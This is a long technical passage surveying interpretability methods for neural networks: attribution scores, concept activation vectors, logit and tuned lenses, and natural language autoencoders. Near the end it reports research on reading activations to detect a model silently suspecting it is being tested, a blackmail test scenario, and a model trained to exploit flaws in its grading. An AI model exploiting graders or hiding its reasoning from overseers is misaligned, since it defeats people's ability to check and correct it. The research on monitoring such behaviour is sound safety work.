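The two scores differ even when the head is linear. If unit j has weight w_j, its influence is w_j, and its conductance is w_j · (z_j(x) − z_j(x′)). Leino and colleagues require the score to equal the weight, an axiom they call linear agreement. Dhamdhere and colleagues treat equality with the product as a sanity check that any good score should pass. The weight is needed to predict the effect of a small change in a unit, and the product is needed to divide the output among the units. Ablation and filter selection can show which score suits a particular purpose, but not that either definition is wrong.

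Leino and colleagues also object that most points on the line from a black image to a photograph are unnaturally dark pictures, so a score based on them can depend on how the network behaves far from its usual data. Measuring influence over real photographs avoids this problem. They suspect that the two kinds of measure have complementary uses.

In the TruLens software, the function named after internal influence multiplies each gradient by the unit's activation unless the user turns this off, according to *Attribution Methods*. The documentation describes this step as a conversion from "influence space" to "attribution space". A user who keeps the default does not get influence as the 2018 paper defines it.

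### Conductance as a path through the hidden layer

Computing conductance from its original definition takes the gradient of every hidden unit with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues found this so slow that they limited their image experiment to 100 photographs. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that most of the work is unnecessary. Let α run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. If the sum over inputs moves inside the average, the part that involves h is

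Σ_i (xi − x′i) · ∂z_j/∂xi = dz_j/dα

This is the rate at which the unit changes as the input moves along the line. The conductance is therefore

Cond_j = ∫ ∂g/∂z_j · (dz_j/dα) dα, for α from 0 to 1

Conductance is thus integrated gradients applied to the head, along the path that the hidden values follow. With n steps, one multiplies the head's gradient at each step by the change in the unit since the previous step and adds up the products. This doesn't require gradients of h.

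Influence and conductance both combine values of ∂g/∂z_j from many inputs. Influence weights each value by how common the input is, while conductance weights it by how much the unit's value changes at that point on the path.

A straight line through the hidden layer would give different scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues use the network

z1 = x1², z2 = x2, output = √z1 · z2

For nonnegative inputs, the output is x1·x2. With baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), integrated gradients gives each input a score of 1/2. Since z1 depends only on x1 and z2 only on x2, each hidden unit should also get 1/2. They do along the curved path, but along a straight line in the hidden layer, z1 gets 1/3 and z2 gets 2/3. The paper prints 2/3 for z1 because its integral omits a factor of 1/2, but the argument still holds because it depends only on the score differing from 1/2.

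The path can also double back. In the new coordinates of the example network, as the input moves from (0,0) to (1,1), u1 rises from 0 to 1 at the halfway point and then falls back to 0. The gains and losses cancel, so all three units have a conductance of 0. Completeness holds because the output is 0 at both ends. But raising u1 by 0.1 at the input (1,1) would raise the output by 0.1, which matches its influence of 1.

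The original case for integrated gradients included a claim that only methods based on paths satisfy certain axioms, completeness among them. The claim relied on a theorem about sharing costs, which covers only paths that never double back and functions that never decrease. A neural network's output can decrease, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gave an example of a path that doubles back and still satisfies the axioms. The paper repaired the claim by adding an axiom that no part of the input may get a negative score if no move from the baseline towards the input lowers the output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) has since proved the uniqueness of integrated gradients from other sets of axioms. The question remains open for hidden units, and Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge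 that they would need another axiom to prove that conductance is the only suitable measure.

Lundstrom and colleagues also tested conductance by setting units of ResNet-152, another image classifier, to zero. In an early convolutional layer, removing the units with the highest average conductance first quickly ruined accuracy, while removing the lowest first preserved it better than a random order did. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference. They suggest that a classifier with 1,000 categories uses all the units of that layer about equally. Ranking the layer's units for lemons alone did work. When they removed the units that mattered least for lemons, the network became better at recognising lemons than at recognising the median class. This fits the VGG16 experiment, in which Leino and colleagues also ranked the units of a late layer separately for each class.

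### Scores for single units in language models

Researchers now use such scores mainly to find a few important units among the hundreds of thousands in a language model. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) checked gradient × activation against an earlier, more compute-intensive analysis that had identified 28 units that carry out addition in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The top 40 units by size of score included 17 of the 28. For questions about weekdays, they included 14 of 15 known units. The study uses the score to select candidates, then tests them by changing their values. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) still uses conductance, applying the formula of Shrikumar and colleagues to whole token positions to measure how much each one matters at each layer.

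The number of units needed to reproduce a model's output can depend heavily on the choice of coordinates. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the units that make Llama 3.1 8B choose "are" over "is" after "The parents". They measured this preference as the logit of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. They ranked units by a form of integrated gradients, kept the top ones, and replaced the rest with their averages. They needed about a hundredth as many units when they used the activations inside the feedforward layers as when they used the coordinates of those layers' outputs. They attribute this to the activation function, which acts on each inner unit separately but not on the outputs. They then replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which treats the model as linear around each input and needs one backward pass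 instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 units were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost completely.

Gradient scores can still miss units that matter. Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved that methods satisfying both completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients, can fail to beat random guessing at predicting how a model responds to local changes. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites this theorem and presents a method that learns a ranking through direct trials instead. At each training step, the method picks a random number k, largely replaces the parts outside the top k with their values from another input, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original output. On a public benchmark for finding the important parts of language models, it scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next-best entry.

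## Concepts as directions inside a layer

Influence and conductance score one unit at a time, but a concept such as "striped" may correspond to a direction in the layer, meaning a particular combination of changes in many units. Kim and colleagues' method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), finds this direction with a linear probe on the internal representation. It then uses the head's gradient to measure how the output responds to a small step in that direction.

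### From example pictures to a score

Suppose we want to know whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. We collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, run both through h, and train a linear classifier to tell their representations apart. The network itself does not have to be trained with labels for stripes. The classifier's weights form a vector that points towards the striped side of the boundary, and scaling this vector to length 1 gives the concept vector v.

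Let g be the function from the representation to the logit for "zebra". The sensitivity of an image x to the concept is

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v

Here ∇g lists the head's gradients with respect to all the units, and the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. S(x) is positive if a small step towards "striped" raises the logit. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which this happens:

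TCAV = (images in the class with S(x) > 0) / (all images in the class)

Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the vector many times, typically 500, with new random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. Later studies use fewer runs, such as 30 in *E-TCAV* (2026) and 20 in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026). The second study compares the scores with those of vectors trained only on random pictures, instead of with 0.5.

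To check the method, Kim and colleagues wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words. They then measured each network's accuracy without the captions, which shows roughly how much it relied on the picture. All four recognised cabs mainly from the picture. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on the picture. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" followed the same pattern.

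For comparison, 50 people looked at saliency maps, which use gradients to highlight important pixels, and rated how much the picture and the caption mattered to the model. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The comparison somewhat favors TCAV, because it was given the two candidate concepts, while the people had to interpret the maps themselves.

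### When the effect changes sign

One concept in the example network is "x1 is 1". Changing x1 from 0 to 1 always flips the answer, but which way it flips depends on x2.

| x2 | Change in (z1, z2, z3) | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 1) | +1 |
| 1 | (1, 1, 1) | −1 |
| Average | (1, 0.5, 1) | 0 |

A simple way to get a concept vector is to take the average representation of inputs with the concept and subtract the average representation of inputs without it. This gives the last row, (1, 0.5, 1). Its dot product with the head's gradient, (1, −2, 0), is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the sensitivity is zero for every input. The TCAV score is also 0, the same as for a concept that lowers the output for every input.

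The result depends on the choice of examples. If a share q of the examples in each group has x2 = 1, the vector is (1, q, 1) and the sensitivity is 1 − 2q. The concept therefore appears to raise the output when q is below 1/2 and to lower it when q is above 1/2.

Using a different classifier does not solve the problem. The classifier with the widest gap between the two groups has weights (0, 0, 1), which also give zero sensitivity. The weights (0.1, 0, 1) and (−0.1, 0, 1) also separate the groups perfectly, but their sensitivities are +0.1 and −0.1, so their TCAV scores are 1 and 0.

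Cutting the network just before ReLU is more informative, because raising x1 by 1 changes the three sums by (1, 1, 1) whatever x2 is, so the concept has one fixed direction. If v is not scaled to length 1, the sensitivity equals the output's gradient with respect to x1, so the individual sensitivities would show the change of sign. The TCAV score could still hide it, because a concept that raises the output for half the inputs and lowers it for the other half scores 0.5, which the significance test treats as no effect.

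### The same concept at two layers

Moving the cut by one step changed the answer in the example network. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, asked when concept vectors at two layers can mean the same thing. Let F be the part of the network between the layers, v a vector at the first and w a vector at the second. The two are consistent if adding v before F always has the same effect as adding w after it:

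F(a + v) = F(a) + w for every activation a

A single ReLU breaks this condition. If v = 1 and a = −2, adding v changes the input from −2 to −1, and ReLU returns 0 both times, so w would have to be 0. At a = 1, adding the same v raises the output from 1 to 2, so w would have to be 1. The example network has the same problem, since the change of (1, 1, 1) before ReLU becomes (1, 0, 1) after it when x2 is 0 and stays (1, 1, 1) when x2 is 1.

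For differentiable functions, Nicolson and colleagues proved that a consistent pair exists only if F has the form

F(a) = p(a) + M·a + b

where p repeats whenever a moves by v, M·a is a linear part that is not zero, and b is a constant. Since w is the same for every a, differentiating the condition gives F′(a + v) = F′(a). The slope of F therefore repeats, and integrating it gives the formula. An example is F(a) = a + sin(2πa), with v = w = 1.

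The researchers think it unlikely that a network would contain a wave whose period matches a concept vector. With many units, however, p can also satisfy the condition by staying constant along v. If what a transformer block adds to the residual stream does not depend on the component along v, then v passes through unchanged and w = v. The theorem therefore does not rule out consistent vectors in real networks, and experiments are needed to find out how common they are.

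In the first experiment, the researchers added "striped" vectors at two neighbouring layers of ResNet-50 and measured how much the results differed. The vectors matched better than random directions but not exactly. Searching for the best w by gradient descent reduced the mismatch but did not eliminate it.

An exact match is a strict requirement, so it matters more whether different layers lead to different conclusions. Nicolson and colleagues counted the layers whose TCAV score lay above that of random vectors and computed

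consistency = |2 · (share of layers above random − 0.5)|

This measure is 1 if the effect has the same direction in every layer and 0 if half the layers give each direction. The experiments used ResNet-50 and a small network trained on Elements, the paper's artificial dataset of coloured and textured shapes.

| | Elements | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Average consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Layers evenly split | 5.5% of cases | 2.1% of cases |
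| Consistency of 0.5 or less | 23% of cases | 14% of cases |

A consistency of 0.5 means that a quarter of the layers disagree with the rest. Such conflicts can occur even when the probes are accurate. For the class "solid red squares", crosses appeared to raise the score at one layer and lower it at the next, although shape probes were over 93% accurate at every layer. The researchers recommend testing several layers. They exclude layers followed only by linear steps, where the gradient is the same for every input, so each vector scores exactly 0 or 1, as in the example network.

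*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead merges the vectors from all layers into one and translates it back into a vector for each layer. For "dotted" and the class "zebra" in the image classifier GoogleNet, this reduced the standard deviation of the scores across layers from 0.218 to 0.019. Merging removes the need to choose a layer. But the training procedure penalises differences between the layers' scores, so their agreement is not evidence that the concept has the same effect at each layer. If its effects do differ, the merged vector can hide the differences.

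### Vectors that mean more than their label

A vector trained on striped pictures may also respond to other features those pictures share. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement and measured it with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. They trained networks on three versions of the Elements dataset. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common. In the second, only triangles could be red, and in the third, all triangles were red as well. The "red" and "triangle" vectors had no positive similarity in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

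This affected the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the first version, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers, but in the second, "red" did too. The network recognised all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so the researchers consider it unlikely that the network used colour. This is weak evidence, because counting red as an extra sign of a triangle would not make the network miss any striped triangles. Red striped squares would be a better test, but the second version contains none.

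Even without such correlations, a vector can have a broader meaning than its label. Each object in Elements has only one colour, and the "red" vector often had negative similarity with "blue" and "green", so it also meant "not blue" and "not green". A vector can also encode location. For the class "striped triangles on the left", a vector trained on stripes on the left scored high, while one trained on stripes on the right often did no better than random vectors. Researchers can train such location-specific vectors to test whether a network treats a concept differently in different places.

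The amount of correlation a probe can tolerate varies. In experiments in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), probes identified concepts about equally well until the correlation between pairs of concepts in the training data reached 0.5, and less well beyond that.

Nicolson and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and tested it for clinical concepts such as regular and irregular blood vessels. The probes were right only 50% to 65% of the time when the contrast images were random skin images, and 60% to 75% of the time when experts had labelled the contrast images as lacking the concept. The TCAV scores still looked convincing, because many agreed across layers and the irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a doctor would expect.

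The vectors gave reason for doubt. With the second kind of contrast, "regular vessels" had a similarity of 0.11 with its opposite, "irregular vessels", and zero or negative similarity with every other concept. The researchers suspect this happened because the two concepts shared a contrast set. If both vectors separate images with visible vessels from the same set of images without them, both partly mean "has vessels". They concluded that neither set of clinical scores was meaningful. A concept can pass the significance test, agree across layers and fit medical knowledge even though its vector represents something other than that concept.

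Probes for possible distractions, such as a ruler in the picture, were 80% to 90% accurate. But results at one layer indicated that rulers raise the melanoma score, and results at another indicated that they lower it, even though the two layers' probe accuracies differed by less than one percentage point.

### Unstable scores

The random photographs are a separate source of error. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the same analysis can give a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of the vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples and the set of concept examples is fixed. Their experiments with images, text, tables and image-text models showed the same pattern for several ways of computing the vector. In their comparison on tabular data, subtracting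 the averages gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of compute.

Researchers can use this to estimate how many examples they need for a stable vector, but the TCAV score often remained as variable as before. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, and even a tiny error in the vector can change the sign of a sensitivity near zero. In the example network, which is an extreme case, the true sensitivity to x1 is exactly 0, so a sample with slightly too many x2 = 1 inputs gives a score of 0, and one with slightly too few gives a score of 1. More examples bring the vector closer to (1, 0.5, 1), but the sign is still about equally likely to be positive or negative. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend using one large sample to get a stable vector, and averaging over many runs of modest size to get a stable score.

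Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, change the score instead. They replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

α-TCAV = average of Φ(α · S(x)) over the images in the class

The function Φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at 0, so a sensitivity near zero counts as about half a vote. As α increases, the score approaches the ordinary TCAV score. The two proposed settings of α use τ, the standard deviation of an image's sensitivity across repeated samples. With α = 1/τ, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior preference for either sign. With α = 1/(τ·√(s − 1)), the expected score equals the average from s separate runs.

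Their formulas give the following variances for a single image and a concept with no true effect.

| Score | Variance |
|---|---|
| Sign only, one vector | 0.25 |
| Sign only, average of five vectors | 0.05 |
| α-TCAV, set to give a probability | 0.083 |
| α-TCAV, set to match the average of five | 0.032 |

None of these values depends on N, so in the probability setting the vote for a neutral concept remains equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 as more examples are collected. If α stays fixed while N grows, the vote instead approaches 1/2.

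Schnoor and colleagues disagree with the advice to divide the examples among many runs, and recommend training one vector on all of them. Smaller samples make each vector noisier, which pulls the average score towards 1/2. On bird photographs, with 40 to 400 examples, the setting that matches five runs gave the lowest variance of the methods they compared and ranked the concepts almost exactly as averaging did.

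α-TCAV addresses sampling error, not entanglement. Some features are more common in certain bird species, so a vector for the feature can partly encode the species. The researchers acknowledge that a smoother score cannot remove this. It doesn't solve the problem of changing signs either. For x1 in the example network, a true sensitivity of 0 becomes a score of 1/2, although every change of x1 flips the output.

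### Dividing a layer among correlated concepts

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) deals with correlated concepts by analysing them together. For each concept, the method estimates how much of a layer's variance it explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome, such as the diagnosis. It first finds combinations of concepts that vary together with combinations of units. It then divides the variance of each combination among the original concepts, starting with the one that has the largest weight. That concept gets all the variance it shares with the others, and each later concept gets only what it adds. The method also reports the share of variance that none of the concepts explains.

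The researchers tested ICON in a simulation with 100 concepts whose true importance they knew. Only 15 of the concepts affected the network's representations. They measured error on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (complete disagreement). At two internal layers, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, while the best competing methods had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. At the final output, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. When the researchers raised the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6, a linear probe gave the irrelevant ones 8 to 12 times as much importance as before, while ICON gave them at most a fifth more.

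They also pasted a microscope-lens artefact into skin images. One network was trained without the artefact, so it could not have learned to use it as a sign of melanoma. They tested this network on image sets in which the correlation between the artefact and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON always assigned the artefact less than 1% of the importance, while the linear probe assigned it up to 12%. In networks trained with the artefact in up to 90% of melanoma images, the importance ICON assigned to it at the output rose to 43%, so ICON did not give the artefact a low score in every network.

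A network distinguished binge drinkers from other people using brain scans, with 60.0% accuracy. ICON indicated that the network mainly used signs of a person's sex. The correct explanation was not known, but the researchers could test this one by retraining the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated. Accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Giving shared variance to the strongest concept is a convention that reduces false alarms, but if a network uses two correlated concepts, the weaker one can get too little credit. If two concepts always occur together, like red and triangle in the third version of Elements, it is impossible to tell from the data which one the network uses. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following up ICON's results with targeted tests.

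ICON also assumes that layers represent concepts linearly, and it doesn't use the head's gradient. In the example network, no weighted sum of x1 and x2 explains any of the output's variance, so if these were the only concepts supplied, ICON would count all of it as unexplained. The user would at least know that something was missing, but the researchers note that the user can't tell from the unexplained share whether a concept is missing or nonlinear.

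## Reading a middle layer with another part of a model

Probes and concept vectors can find only properties that someone chose to look for, because they need labelled examples of each one. A language model's output matrix, which comes after the last block, turns vectors into words. Researchers can apply it to a vector from a middle layer to get a list of words without labelled examples. Some researchers instead give the vector to a complete language model that describes it in sentences, or join the first part of one network to the head of another. The results of all these methods can be misleading because the representation goes to a part that did not originally receive it.

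### The logit lens

The simplest version is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist presented in the post *interpreting GPT* (2020). Let z be the residual stream at one position after some block, and let F1, F2, … be what the remaining blocks add to it. The model's logits are

g(z) = U · norm(z + F1 + F2 + …)

where U has one row per token in the vocabulary and norm rescales the vector. The logit lens leaves out the remaining blocks:

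lens(z) = U · norm(z)

Suppose each vector has two numbers, there is no rescaling, and the vocabulary has two tokens, with the row (2, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 2) for "Rome". If the vector after a middle block is (0.5, 0.4), the lens gives the logits 1.0 and 0.8, and softmax gives "Paris" a probability of 55%. The remaining blocks add (1.5, −0.2), so the final vector is (2, 0.2), its logits are 4 and 0.4, and the probability of "Paris" rises to 97%.

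nostalgebraist tried this on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 blocks, 1,600 numbers per position and 50,257 tokens. In the early layers, the top guesses were nonsense or words of roughly the right type. By the middle there was often a good guess, which the later layers refined. After "GPT-3, an aut", for example, one early guess continued the word as "autoreceptor" before the model settled on "autoregressive".

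The lens can also miss information that the model has. In one text, the model had to copy the word "plasma" from an earlier sentence. The lens ranked "plasma" first only in the very last layers, although the model must have kept some record of it until then. nostalgebraist chose the name "lens" because the method extracts only part of what the activations contain.

### When layers use different coordinates

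The logit lens assumes that a middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. nostalgebraist points out that this doesn't have to be true, since a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same outputs. In the two-token example, suppose the middle layer stores its two numbers in the opposite order, as (0.4, 0.5), and the next block swaps them back. The model still gives "Paris" 97%, but the lens now shows "Rome" at 55%.

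The coordinates probably stay fairly stable, because each block adds to the stream instead of overwriting it, and training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. But even if the coordinates never change, the lens misleads when later blocks add much the same vector for every text. Suppose they add (0.5, 0) on average. For the middle vector (0.3, 0.4), the lens shows "Rome" at 55%. Adding the average gives (0.8, 0.4), and "Paris" leads with 69%.

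Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens fails on several models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read.

They also measured the lens's bias. For each token v in the vocabulary, let p(v) be the probability that the model's final layer gives it, averaged over many texts, and let q(v) be the same average for the lens. The bias is the divergence between the two:

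bias = Σ p(v) · log2(p(v) / q(v))

For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, this was about 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the final predictions of two Pythia models, one with 160 million parameters and the other with 12 billion, differed by only 0.0068 bits on this measure. A bias this large makes the lens favour certain tokens whatever the text. If its top prediction changes from one layer to the next, this may be due to a change in the bias rather than progress in the model's computation.

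### Translating between layers

If the coordinates differ, one can learn a translation. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted a matrix A by linear regression so that A·z comes as close as possible to the vector at the last layer:

A minimises the sum of |A·z − z_last|² over the training examples

They took one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, fitted a separate matrix A for each layer, and then applied the model's usual output step to A·z. They scored each layer by how often its top-ranked token matched the full model's.

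In the 48-layer GPT-2, translation beat direct reading by more than 20 percentage points at every layer up to the 44th. In the early layers, the translated guess matched the final one 28% to 45% of the time. The contrast was even clearer in BERT, where direct reading's guess almost never matched the final one in the first ten layers. The researchers also checked by hand whether the top five guesses at each layer of BERT fitted the sentence grammatically. With translation, 85.4% did, compared with 52.8% for direct reading. One test sentence left out the month or year of someone's shoulder surgery. At layer 12, direct reading gave "cyclist" and "emergencies", while translation gave 2009 and 2008. The model's final guesses were September and November.

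The matrix works on one position at a time, so it cannot gather information from the rest of the text. When it predicts the final token correctly, the position already held enough information for that prediction without later attention. The matrices also worked on other kinds of text. Swapping those fitted on Wikipedia with those fitted on news articles lowered GPT-2's scores by 5.5 to 8 points on average and made almost no difference to BERT.

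The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues adds a constant vector and uses a different training target:

tuned lens(z) = U · norm(A·z + b)

In the two-token example, A can swap the coordinates back and b can supply the average addition of (0.5, 0). Training adjusts both to minimise the divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones. Regression penalises errors in every coordinate equally, even if the output matrix barely responds to them, while this objective penalises only errors that change the prediction. This method needs more training than regression, with 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The two groups worked at the same time, and neither compared its method with the other's.

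Across models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens and had much less bias. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it by further training. At worst, its divergence from Vicuna's final predictions was 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna. The researchers also used the sequence of predictions from layer to layer to detect prompts containing malicious instructions, often with nearly perfect accuracy.

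### Has the model computed the answer yet?

A translator can be powerful enough to do the computation of later layers itself. Suppose that a middle layer encodes only that a text is about France, as (1, 0), with (0, 1) for Italy, and that a later block looks up the capital. A translator trained to match the final predictions will learn to turn the France direction into the "Paris" direction, because a matrix can hold a small lookup table. The lens will then show "Paris" at a layer where the model has computed only "France".

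Belrose and colleagues train the lens to match the model's own prediction instead of the correct next word, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts the model lacks. If the model wrongly predicts "Lyon" as the capital, the lens is trained to predict "Lyon" too. But the later blocks help produce that target, so training still rewards the lens for predicting their effect.

They also tested whether the lens relies on features that matter to the model. They found the directions in the stream that most influence the lens and removed them from the model's own activations. Removing these directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the output, which is good evidence that the lens isn't picking up accidental patterns. The test doesn't settle the timing, because the France direction would also pass. Removing it would stop the model from finding the capital.

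The translators are linear, which limits how much of the later layers' computation they can do. In the example network, no linear translation of the inputs x1 and x2 can predict "exactly one", so the answer cannot appear before the hidden layer. A correct guess at layer 20 therefore shows that one linear step on that position's vector is enough to reach the answer. Claiming that the model has "decided" by layer 20 would also require knowing that the later layers do not perform that step.

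Newer lenses compute their matrix from the model's derivatives. The Jacobian lens, introduced in 2026, averages Jacobians over many token positions. A Jacobian is a table of how each output of a computation responds to each of its inputs. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives that spoil the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the groups with poor results. It revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the Jacobian lens did. It may suit the France example better, since the aim there is to find "France" and not to predict "Paris" early. But it still uses one matrix per layer, so it cannot represent an effect whose sign depends on the input, like that of x1 in the example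 network.

### From an activation to sentences

A list of tokens is a poor way to express an idea such as "the user is probably not a native speaker". Patchscopes, a method from 2024, uses a complete language model to interpret activations. A researcher writes a prompt that asks for a description and contains a placeholder, replaces the placeholder's vector with an activation from a run on another text, and lets the model finish the prompt. The first part of the run on the other text thus supplies a vector to the rest of the run on the prompt.

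This requires no training, but the model has to interpret a vector that would not normally appear in that place. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ability in OLMo 3 32B, a language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. The model read nine numbered sentences, and the researchers added a vector four times as long as a typical activation to its activations for one of them. They then asked the model which sentence's activations they had changed, and trained a linear probe to identify that sentence from the activations.

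| Stage of training | Linear probe (%) | Model's own answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| Released base model | 99.1 | 89.6 |

Guessing would give 11.1%, so at the earlier stage the model could not report something that was very easy to read from its activations. Even the released model's score fell to 37.7% when the researchers added the vector a few layers later. So a model's failure to report an activation is weak evidence that the information is missing. A correct report also doesn't prove that a model has a general ability to inspect its own computation. A probe on the network before any training was right 37.2% of the time, so the alteration leaves a trace that a model could report without that ability.

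Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, consider trained readers substantially more effective than untrained ones. One type of trained reader, the activation oracle of 2025, is trained to answer questions about activations. Its training examples come from texts where the answer is known, for instance because an instruction earlier in the conversation set the model's topic. Before seeing these examples, the oracle can be trained on unlabelled text to reproduce the words that led up to an activation.

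Asking an oracle questions is convenient but has weaknesses. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. When asked about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently made up a reason involving memorable brand names. An oracle can also guess a plausible answer from the question alone, much as a powerful probe can compute a property that the layer itself has not computed.

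Their own method, the natural language autoencoder, uses neither questions nor labelled activations for its main training. It consists of two language models:

- The verbaliser receives an activation z in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it.
- The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover z. It consists of the first layers of a language model, up to the layer that z came from, followed by a learned linear map with a constant.

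The two train together to reduce the average of |z − ẑ|², where ẑ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions and gets a higher reward for those that lead to better reconstructions. In early attempts the verbaliser produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the source texts.

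They score the result by the share of variance explained. This is the reverse R² that Kutluozen and colleagues used, except that a written description replaces the list of factors and a language model replaces the linear formula. The share reached 0.3 or 0.4 with the summaries alone, and between 0.6 and 0.8 with the full training. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The verbaliser is also slow to use, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation.

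### Are the descriptions true?

A description can allow a good reconstruction and still be false, because the training only tests whether the text as a whole helps to recover the vector, not whether each sentence is correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tested whether the two models were using a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

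They then had another language model extract claims about the source text from each description and check them. A substantial share of the verbaliser's claims were false, and this share stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstructions improved. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and most false claims were related to the text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use as a test of individual claims.

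These checks cover only statements about the text. The text doesn't show whether a model "suspects a test", so the researchers changed the conditions and observed whether the descriptions changed. They described 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and flagged a response if any description mentioned being evaluated. This happened in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The share of flagged responses exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 sets of test tasks, and in seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Making the tasks more realistic lowered this share or left it unchanged.

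The flagged share is not an estimate of how often the model suspects a test. In one scenario, which tests whether the model will resort to blackmail, the descriptions revealed less suspicion than the model expressed in its answers. Even the descriptions of tokens next to a written suspicion did not mention it. The descriptions also depend on the layer. For a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its grading system, descriptions from a verbaliser for a layer just before the middle mentioned this motive, but those from a verbaliser for a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

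The descriptions have been most useful for suggesting explanations that researchers can check in other ways. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the answer began, as though the user's first language were Russian. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

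A verbaliser might infer more than the activation contains, and this is harder to rule out. It is a full language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could describe structure that isn't there. A linear probe is much less able to do so, but it would miss information stored nonlinearly, which the verbaliser might read.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues work at Anthropic, which used the descriptions when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. They plan to check in future audits whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that the company's interpretability team had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent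 to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving tasks without written reasoning, so reading a model's text may catch fewer problems in future.

### Joining two networks

A reader can also be the head of an entirely different network. Stitching takes two trained networks, f_A = g_A ∘ h_A and f_B = g_B ∘ h_B, and combines the first part of one with the head of the other:

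g_B ∘ T ∘ h_A

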